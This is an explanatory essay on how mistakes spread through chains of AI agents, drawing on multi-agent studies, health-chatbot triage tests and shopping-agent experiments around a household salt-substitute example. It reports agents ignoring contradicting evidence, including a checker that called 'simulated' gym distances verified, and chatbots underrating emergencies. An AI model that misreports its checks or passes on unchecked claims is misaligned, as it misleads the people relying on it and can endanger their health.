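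The spectral radius describes what happens after many rounds, but a chain of five agents finishes long before then. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes directed networks in which a small disturbance grows strongly for a while even though the system is stable in the long run. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) gives a one-way path as the simplest example and likens it to a broken ring. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) attach a condition to their threshold that amounts to requiring a route from every agent to every other, which a one-way chain doesn't have.

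Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a large cascade either. When Xie, Zhu and colleagues added a strict filter on messages, βρ(A) still exceeded δ by 0.07 in one network and 0.15 in another, but the false claim reached only 4% and 8% of agents. A margin of 0.07 means growth of about 7% per round, so the claim spreads little in a short run.

The model's close fit to the data is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two numbers for each layout to match four points on a curve. They also started every agent in the model at the first round's average adoption rate, so the simulated claim doesn't begin at one agent and travel down the chain. Copying a codeword is also probably easier than accepting a false statement, and tests with false claims in real agent frameworks have to be judged separately.

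Niu and colleagues tested a closed ring of six copies of grok-4.3, a current model. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability, and one began with a false answer that it reported to its two neighbours. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the answer in the first round. In the 12 tasks followed to the end, an average of one of the five other agents adopted it. First-round adoptions rose to 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours and 1.67 when each had five. Each neighbour's chance of adopting the answer stayed at one third, so the mistake spread to more agents because more of them read it. Even in these denser layouts, only a third of the other agents had adopted it by the end, since just two of the six agents had sources weak enough for the false report to outweigh. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms that adoptions increase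 with exposure but provides little evidence of how easily an agent accepts a mistake in ordinary use.

For short chains, following the mistake along each route and adding up the results is more natural. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this by treating each agent's turn as a separate step, so even a discussion with several rounds becomes a one-way sequence with an end. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, multiply these responses along each route, and add the routes together. If a planner passes on half of a change and a grocery agent passes on 80% of that, the route contributes 0.4. A second route, say through a shared shopping list, might add 0.3.

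The method needs no condition on how fast errors grow, because every route ends. Across six ways of organising agents, built on three Qwen models, the predicted order of sensitivity matched the measured order well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). The predicted sizes were less accurate, off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also needs test runs of each agent with and without the error, which nobody is likely to have for one household's particular set of connected apps.

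### The book that cost $23 million

In a loop, the output returns as input, so the same small error can act again. The clearest consumer example predates language models. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen wrote that a member of his laboratory had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

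The two new copies came from established sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so its price had to cover that cost. Such pricing rules were ordinary, and *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the Financial Times on software that let sellers keep their prices, for example, always $1 below a rival's.

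Each rule made sense for its own seller, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every cycle. At one cycle a day, the price doubled about every three days. Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, and eight more cycles at that rate give almost exactly the $23,698,655.93 at which it peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, bordeebook's price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to its peak.

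The price in this loop rises if the sellers' factors multiply to more than one. Had both sellers undercut each other by 0.17%, the product would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved roughly every 204 cycles. Eisen notes that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A ceiling of $500 would have stopped the climb from $134.97 within six days, but instead the price rose until somebody noticed. The error was enormous, but the harm was probably small because hardly anyone would pay millions for a textbook. The salt substitute is the opposite case, since every order looks normal.

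### Closing the salt loop

In the salt example, the chain ends when the grocery agent places the order. Suppose the household also lets the health assistant see its purchases, so that its advice suits what they eat. The order now feeds into the next recommendation, and the three agents form a ring. The spectral radius rises from 0 to 1, and the growth condition becomes β > δ, meaning that agents adopt the mistake more readily than they drop it. A repeat order keeps δ low, because the product appears in the purchase data every month even if no one has reconsidered it.

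The amounts could grow as they did on Amazon. For example, the planner might write recipes to use up what the household has bought, while the grocery agent, to avoid running out, orders 10% more than the recipes need. Both habits are sensible, but together they would triple the monthly quantity in a year. The growth would probably stop sooner, because of packet sizes and because people dislike food that is too salty or bitter.

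A more plausible danger is that the mistake becomes harder to question while the amounts stay the same. After three months, the purchase data show that the household regularly buys salt substitute. The health assistant might treat this as a sign that the product suits the user and leave out the exception next time, although the purchases only reflect its own earlier advice. That advice was the only place where the exception had survived, so an agent that went back to the latest version would no longer find it.

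The blood pressure monitor could strengthen the same impression. If the user eats less sodium and the readings improve, the advice will seem to be working, and for blood pressure it is. But the monitor doesn't measure potassium, and nothing in the loop prompts anyone to order a blood test, which would.

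## Whether chains of language models spread errors or correct them

How often later agents correct errors largely determines whether the planner's lost exception leads to a delivery. Experiments give conflicting evidence on this. In one, a single outdated notice reached every agent in five of six systems, while in another, models that rewrote one another's answers left fewer unsupported claims at each step.

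### An outdated notice

In *From Spark to Fire*, the source of the model of spreading claims described above, Xie and colleagues also tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents with jobs such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers gave the agent that starts the work a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

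In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up using the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did, though this varied considerably between runs. All six teams included a reviewer, but that was not enough to stop the spread.

The notice was part of the first agent's system instructions, the standing directions a developer gives an agent before any user makes a request, so the first agent was following instructions when it used the notice. The later agents received the notice second-hand, in another agent's plan or code, and nearly all of them used it too. But an agent can't tell from general knowledge whether an organisation has moved its data. The experiment therefore shows how far a mistake can spread when it begins as an instruction and is hard to check. It is much weaker evidence about doubtful claims that a later agent could recognise as false.

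The spread also depended on which agent started with the notice. In LangGraph and CrewAI, one coordinator hands out the work and collects the results. When the coordinator had the notice, it spread to 100% of the team. When an ordinary worker had it, the figure was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. These low figures may not show that coordinators filter out their workers' mistakes. If they are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, then in many runs even the worker with the notice never used it, because one agent in a team of four is already 25%. The coordinator may not have called on that worker, or the worker's task may have had nothing to do with the data source.

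Xie and colleagues also argue that mistakes become harder to reverse with time. The notice had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work when someone stepped in at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when someone stepped in at step 6. That number would rise with any delay, even if the agents were willing to change course. It measures how much work must be redone, which matters in a household too, but it doesn't show that agents resist a late correction.

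### Answers that improved

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them for hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or lack support. The score, from 0 (best) to 1, combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement.

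In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next:

| What the next model did with the claim | Share of claims followed |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Made it less wrong | 19.4% |
| Kept the mistake | 21.3% |
| Made it worse | 7.3% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
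| Spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Most of these changes were improvements. Deleting a claim also lowers the hallucination score, but it leaves the reader with less information. The table has no row for correct claims that stayed correct, so it can't show how often a model makes a good input worse.

The main result is hard to interpret because the models always worked in the same order. Answers given third in the chain have an average score of 0.272413, which is also the average for LLaMA-3-70B. The first and second averages likewise match those for GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3, so GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. If LLaMA scores better on this measure regardless of position, the chain would seem to correct mistakes even if each model ignored the others.

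Another comparison, in which the researchers changed the order of the models, helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders where it went last. Its score therefore improved by about 0.09 when it had earlier answers to read, compared with 0.15 for the whole chain. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in either position. The correction therefore appears to be real but smaller than the whole chain's improvement, and the slight loss of accuracy probably comes more from LLaMA than from rewriting itself.

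Jamshidi and colleagues also describe planting errors in early answers and running longer chains of five and seven models, but they report no results for either. The planted errors would have been the closest comparison with the outdated notice. The reported results show only what happens to the models' own mistakes on well-documented subjects, and another model has a fair chance of recognising those mistakes.

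### Does it help to see the original question?

The results may conflict because the models in *Hallucination Cascade* could always go back to the question and the earlier answers. That helps when the problem is lost information. In the text games described earlier, agents that could consult the full record recovered most of what short notes had lost.

It doesn't explain why the outdated notice spread, though. In LangChain, each agent received everything the earlier agents had produced, and in MetaGPT, the later agents read several earlier documents. The notice still reached 89% of agents in one and 100% in the other. With a longer record, an agent can find a missing condition, but it may also see the same mistake several times.

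*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports a more direct test. Three models answered multiple-choice questions in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question and could see the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result and could see both answers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in eight arrangements.

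The repair rates in the paper run from 1.3% to 10.0%, but they appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that arrived with the right answer. The later models would therefore have corrected a larger share of the wrong answers they received. Claude's 10.01% as executor, for example, is exactly 79 out of 789 exam questions. Judging by the planners' average error rates, only about 160 of those questions arrived with a wrong answer, so Claude corrected roughly half of them. The same calculation gives about 14% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-4o.

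These rates depend on which model's mistakes each model received. Claude mostly received GPT-4o's mistakes, while Gemini and GPT-4o more often came after another copy of the same model. The next table compares two chains that began with GPT-4o. The planner's error rate is averaged over the two chains.

| Type of question | Wrong after the GPT-4o planner | Wrong after two more copies of GPT-4o | Wrong after Claude, then Gemini | Gemini working alone |
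|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised exams | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Adding two more copies of GPT-4o brought no overall improvement on logic and programming, but adding Claude and Gemini instead reduced errors on all three kinds of question. Yet the mixed chain never did better than Gemini alone, so the later models may have gained little from the planner's work and solved the questions again themselves. A multiple-choice question contains everything a model needs to do that, but a grocery agent can't work out the health advice again from a shopping list, because the list doesn't include the user's blood pressure readings or medicines.

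A later agent can also ruin a good answer. In a simpler version of the experiment, each model received only the question and the current answer. Gemini answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly when working alone, but a chain that began with Gemini, continued with Claude and ended with GPT-4o got 71.7% right, close to the 69.3% GPT-4o scored alone. With a structured handoff, in which the system checked each output and passed it on in a fixed format, the same chain scored 99.2%.

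Barrak credits the structured handoff with this improvement, but part of the gain came before any handoff. GPT-4o answered 69% of the programming questions correctly by itself and 89% as the planner in the structured version, although the planner had no earlier answer to read. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the instructions for each role, must also have helped.

### Evidence that nobody used

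An agent may have what it needs to catch a mistake and still not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents that answered questions or wrote programs. In the 88 runs where the researchers could compare positions, the median mistake entered early, 18% of the way through the run.

In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the run ended. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Most often, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

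An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically the team made a new plan and changed its next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. In ten runs the mistake began at a handoff, when a manager passed its team a garbled or different task, so the team worked on the wrong question.

The sample contains only failures, so the 88% doesn't measure how often agents fail to correct mistakes. Suppose agents find evidence against a mistake in 1,000 runs. In 900 they act on it and succeed, and in the other 100 they ignore it and fail. A study of only the failures would find that no agent had acted on the evidence, even though agents corrected the mistake in 90% of the runs.

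The individual labels may also be unreliable. Claude, a language model, read the runs and filled in the records, and Wang and colleagues have no figures on how often human readers would agree with it. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin within one step of that mark in 59% of them. In about 16 of the 95 runs, a content filter stopped the team, and the program running the experiment then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

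Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, studied agents that use tools to answer questions about satellite and aerial images, for example to detect vehicles or measure an area. They avoided the problem of looking only at failures by collecting 1,229 runs, successful or not. Among these, they found the runs in which a tool had worked normally but returned a wrong result that nobody had planted. An agent using GPT-5 carried the error into its final answer in 82.0% of the affected tasks. For two agents using GPT-4o, on other sets of tasks, the figures were 91.5% and 93.2%.

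The agent in these tests relied on a tool rather than another agent, but the situation resembles a handoff because the agent received a tidy result with little sign of how the tool had reached it. The researchers then required each tool to also return its working, such as the outlines of the objects it had counted. A separate copy of the same model compared this evidence with the image before the agent could use the result. In one case, a tool measuring small vehicles had included a swimming pool and returned an area of 507 square metres. The checker rejected this result, and a second attempt gave 34 square metres, which was within the accepted range.

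Adding these checks to the system cut the share of errors that reached the final answer by 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points. If the system's rates without the checks were like those above, more than half of the errors still got through. The improvement still shows that an agent may accept a mistake that the same model would reject when given the evidence and told to check it.

### What larger collections of failures add

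Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises several larger studies. One of them, MAST, covers more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven frameworks. The frameworks' failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%. Poor checking, including stopping too early, accounts for 23.5% of the failures. Agents ignoring another agent's input account for only 1.9%, and agents withholding information account for 0.85%.

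The labels behind those last two figures describe how a run went wrong, not where the mistake began, so the figures don't show that handoffs are rarely the problem. When Wang and colleagues applied the same labels to their own runs, they labelled 44 of them "incorrect verification". The mistakes in those 44 runs had begun in five different ways, including invented facts, misread observations and garbled tasks.

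MAST also found fewer failures in systems with an explicit checker, and one of its examples is MetaGPT. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, however, the outdated notice reached every agent in MetaGPT. Both findings can be true because a checker can catch many ordinary mistakes by running a program or comparing it with the request, without being able to detect that a notice is out of date.

The Silo-Bench study ran 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information its team needed to solve a problem. According to Meiklejohn, the agents contacted the right teammates and exchanged the right information, but often failed to combine it into a correct answer. In a household, giving the grocery agent access to the medication list might therefore not be enough. The agent would also have to recognize that the list is relevant to buying salt.

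### What the 17-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the spread of errors look far worse than any of these experiments do. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations with nine models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, and teams with a coordinator 4.4-fold.

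The figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination problems cause, based on the amount of text in the records. The 17.2 figure can't mean 17.2 times as many failures, because single agents failed 43% of the time on one set of planning tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 700%. When Kim and colleagues compare failed tasks, teams fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

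The 17.2 figure doesn't measure mistakes passing between agents either, because agents in the separate teams don't read each other's work and a final step only joins their outputs. The paper nevertheless attributes the figure to "unchecked error propagation", which can confuse readers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes both figures next to a formula for the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. Under the formula's assumptions, that ratio can never exceed the number of agents.

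The effect of using a team depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6%, and teams whose agents worked separately 17.0%.

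Each step in Minecraft depends on the one before, as when a recipe becomes a shopping list and then an order. But the researchers gave teams and single agents the same total budget, and the teams used much of theirs on coordination. They split short jobs needlessly, with one agent looking up a recipe and another checking materials that every agent could already see. The poor results may therefore come more from wasted effort than from spreading mistakes. None of the four kinds of team was a one-way chain, so the study can't provide a correction rate for the salt example.

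### When a mistake spreads and when it dies out

The results of these experiments may differ because the receiving agent had a way to check some mistakes but not others. A model can compare a claim about photosynthesis with what it learned in training, and it can solve an exam question again. It cannot use either method to check where an organisation keeps its data or which medicines a particular user takes. Mistakes about a household are therefore likely to pass through more handoffs uncorrected than mistakes about general knowledge.

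An agent that can check an earlier result may still not do so if checking isn't part of its task. The agents with the satellite images could have looked at the picture again, but their task was to answer the question, and they mostly accepted the tool's result. In *Hallucination Cascade*, by contrast, each model had to produce a fresh answer, which gave it a reason to reconsider the earlier ones. Most consumer agents are closer to the satellite case. The planner can produce a week of meals, and the grocery agent can fill a basket, without checking whether the advice suits the user.

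Instructions can make an agent even less likely to object. MAS-FIRE, another study that Meiklejohn summarises, deliberately introduced faults into teams of agents. For the "blind trust" fault, the researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 then scored 6.3% for robustness, against 70.6% for the older and generally weaker DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

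The order to trust was the fault, so these scores don't measure how much either model would trust a colleague without that order. But a developer could easily give a grocery agent a similar order, such as "buy everything the recipes call for". Strict obedience can also protect the user. In the office tasks described earlier, an instruction to check for authorisation stopped nearly all forbidden actions.

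Running the next agent on a different model probably helps. The chain of three GPT-4o copies suggests that models can't correct mistakes they share. A household that connects products from several companies may get this benefit without planning it. A different model would make little difference in the salt substitute case, because no model can account for a medicine that nobody has mentioned.

Rechecking earlier work can also help, but only if the check uses new information. Meiklejohn reports that one-way chains in MAS-FIRE were extremely vulnerable, while designs in which agents returned to earlier steps scored 79% to 91%. In the salt loop described earlier, the purchase data add no new information. A useful check would compare the order with the user's current prescriptions.

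Newer models may do better, but these experiments provide little evidence about them. The most recent model whose effect on errors in a chain was measured is GPT-5.3, in *Hallucination Cascade*. Liu and colleagues also ran their complete system with GPT-5.5, which answered 70.2% of one set of satellite questions correctly, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5, but they don't report how often GPT-5.5 accepted a tool's mistake.

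## From health advice to a purchase

The experiments above used research pipelines, but households use commercial products, which researchers have mostly tested one link at a time. For the salt example, the most useful tests cover a health assistant, people acting on a chatbot's advice, and agents that shop.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports how well ChatGPT Health did at triage, which means judging how urgent a medical problem is. The team, at Mount Sinai in New York, ran the main test between 9 and 11 January 2026, just after ChatGPT Health launched.

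The researchers wrote 30 cases, each once with measurements such as blood results and once without. They made 16 versions of each of these 60 vignettes, varying the patient's race and gender, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting messages, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three doctors judged the right level for each case. Half of the cases had one correct level, and the other half had two neighbouring ones.

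In the cases with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at the ends. It was right on 93% of the cases that needed a doctor within a few weeks, but it told 65% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It also rated 52% of the emergencies too low, typically advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52% figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all about two conditions. After a reviewer questioned how few emergencies there were, the team added four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health recognised them every time.

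| Emergency | Answers | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six conditions, there were 33 misses in 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is the miss rate for real emergencies, because both depend on which conditions the team chose.

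In several of the missed asthma cases, ChatGPT Health described the danger but still chose the lower level. In one answer, it called the attack "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment". A downstream agent given only the chosen level would not receive that warning.

In the borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of answers without reassurance from friends or family and 13.3% with it, mostly towards less urgent care. Shifts were four times as common with reassurance. The published odds ratio is higher, at 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), because it estimates the effect within a single case, and some cases shift much more easily than others. Nearly all the shifts towards less urgent care stayed within the range that the doctors accepted, and only three of the 480 borderline answers fell below it. Reassurance had no significant effect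 in the clear cases.

In a chain, the reassurance could come from another agent, such as a fitness app that reports normal readings. The test didn't include reassurance from an agent, but it showed that a remark from someone else can change the advice in close cases.

The test measured urgency, so the 52% doesn't measure how often a health assistant would fail to mention potassium. One borderline case involved a kidney patient with leg cramps and high potassium. It was one of 12 cases that fell between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency", and 382 of the 384 answers to those cases were acceptable. Dietary advice may be weaker. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on nutrition and four other subjects prone to misinformation, but it dates from February 2025 and covers much older models.

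### How the form of the answer changes the result

OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health this way. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said the company designed it for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access.

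Two of the three reviewers made similar points in the journal's published peer reviews. One doubted that real patients would write such messages, or that a model forced to choose a level would give the same advice as it does freely. The same reviewer noted that the 16 versions of each vignette mostly produced the same answer, so the test was effectively smaller than its 960 responses suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, well-organised vignettes are the best case, and that the model was unlikely to do better with incomplete messages. Their argument holds if the patient sends one message, but less clearly if the assistant can ask for missing information.

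Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the original messages and versions rewritten in a patient's own style. The models either chose a triage level or answered freely, and two further models read the free answers and assigned levels to them. The results below are for the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that the 52% figure came from.

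| Message | Answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Model chooses the level | 16.7% |
| Patient's style | Model chooses the level | 20.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |

The free-text misses in the patient's style were milder than their percentage alone would indicate. The models had advised patients to be seen the same day, and often added when to go straight to the emergency department, but the scorers counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues base the emergency label on asthma guidelines and on measurements that point to approaching respiratory failure. Without the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's misses fall from 33 in 64 to 5 in 32.

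Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. The model also generated a new answer for each format, so the gap between 21% and 50% reflects changes in both the advice and how the scorers read it.

Even so, the scoring resembles a handoff between agents. In about 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the model didn't know, such as the patient's blood sugar. The scorers were told to rate the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. The planner in the salt example did the same when it kept the salt substitute and dropped the exception. If a health assistant also stated its decision in a fixed form, as the models did when they chose a level, the next agent would have less to interpret.

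### Versions since the relaunch

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the triage test on the July 2026 version of ChatGPT's health feature, although Mount Sinai says in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the team plans to test updated versions. In the closest substitute, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to the relaunched product on 4 and 5 August. They compared the style and medical content of its answers with those of ordinary ChatGPT, but did not judge whether the advice was right. The medical content was nearly indistinguishable when both used the same model and no medical records were connected.

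The health feature didn't activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about another person's health. This could matter in a household where one person plans meals for everyone. The cook's records wouldn't include a partner's blood pressure medicine, and a question about the partner might not activate the health feature.

The underlying models have improved since January. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May, missed warning signs or referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses to make the comparison. OpenAI also found that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

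Earlier upgrades did not always make advice safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses 15,555 real health conversations from four countries and rates about one in five as high-risk when considering each answer by itself. The high-risk share rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the study, but OpenAI now uses newer ones for health.

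### Advice before questions

In the salt example, the health assistant could have asked about medicines before suggesting anything. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models ask first when they need to. Its cases, adapted from medical exchanges, reveal the patient's situation in up to three steps, and at some steps the right response is to ask for more information. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked in only 33.5% of their answers at those steps. They often recommended care before they had the missing facts.

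Another model gave each answer a single label, so an answer that combined advice with questions could count as advice. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT suggested sitting down and sipping water, listed symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, and put its questions at the end. Answers that give advice first and then ask questions may explain why Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's health feature asked for more information in 91% of its answers.

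A person can reply to the question at the end of the answer, but a meal planner that takes its instructions from that answer might use the advice and ignore the question, and then nobody would mention the medicine.

The planner couldn't use a confidence rating to identify which answers need checking. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

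### The person as a link

Today people usually take health advice to the shop themselves, and they lose information too. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 randomised study in Nature Medicine. They gave 1,298 adults descriptions of ten medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used whatever source they liked.

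When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right kind of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than participants without them. The biggest loss therefore occurred in the conversations between participants and models.

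Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, attributes the loss both to participants, who left out details or misread the answers, and to the models, which gave too much weight to single terms and answered similar symptoms inconsistently. A consultation has two handoffs, from the person to the model and back, and a test that gives the model complete vignettes tests neither handoff.

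The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from the spring of 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, and connected medical records could supply some of what users forget. One AI platform designed specifically for assessing symptoms has already done better. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people were less uncertain and used health care more appropriately after an assessment on that platform. Bean's participants, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what to tell a general chatbot.

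Replacing the person with an agent would remove some of these errors, since software can pass on a long message in full. But it would also remove the only participant who knows things nobody wrote down, such as a prescription collected yesterday.

### Sodium bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then developed hallucinations. His symptoms came from bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many medicines contained bromide. He spent three weeks in hospital.

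The man had read that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the chatbot's answer was about those uses, he lost the purpose of the advice at the handoff, just as the planner lost the exception. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what answer he got from ChatGPT. When they asked an older version, GPT-3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

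The man placed this order himself, without software. He had to find an unusual chemical, pay for it and put it on his food, and none of those steps stopped him. A grocery agent might have protected him by accident, because supermarkets don't normally sell sodium bromide. It wouldn't protect anyone this way from potassium chloride, which supermarkets do sell.

### Agents that shop

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of 22 shopping agents. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that each agent made 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The overall success rate was about 57%. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse led with 82%, a Claude agent reached 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%.

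The shopper was another agent, which volunteered only some of the needs on its list. For a television, these might include a 30-day return window and compatibility with a child's games console. To succeed, the buying agent had to draw out the missing needs in a reasonable time and then buy a product that met them. Many failed, either by buying the wrong product or by finding nothing suitable, though only the first kind of failure would leave a household with something it didn't want.

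The ranking is rough, because an agent that succeeds on 12 of 15 trips could plausibly have a true success rate from about 55% to 93%. The scoring is also unclear, since 82%, 76% and 64% don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 15.

Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it earns money when people pay by card, is building tools for purchases by agents, and works with OpenAI on payments in ChatGPT. A failure rate near one half doesn't make agents look good, but it supports Visa's message that they need more infrastructure before consumers can trust them. Visa's head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, told Fortune that the technology is "not there yet" but that consumers will soon be able to delegate.

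The test is harder than the salt example in one way, because choosing a television for someone with half-stated wishes is harder than finding one product from a recipe. But it is also easier, because Visa's shopper could answer a question about its needs, whereas a grocery agent working from a recipe would have to go back to the user to ask about medicines.

### What sways a buying agent

If the shopping list entry is just "salt substitute", the grocery agent has to choose a product. Some salt substitutes are mostly potassium chloride, while herb and spice blends can serve the same purpose with far less potassium. Whether the missing exception does any harm could therefore depend on which product the agent chooses.

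Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied such choices in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers randomly changed their positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three main models favoured the top row. Based on the published estimates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The favoured column varied by model, and telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference.

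An "Overall Pick" badge also made agents more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" tag made them less likely to. An agent's distrust of labelled advertisements wouldn't protect the user from the commercial steering described earlier, because that came from the company behind the model. Sellers can adapt too. When a seller's AI rewrote a product description once, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent.

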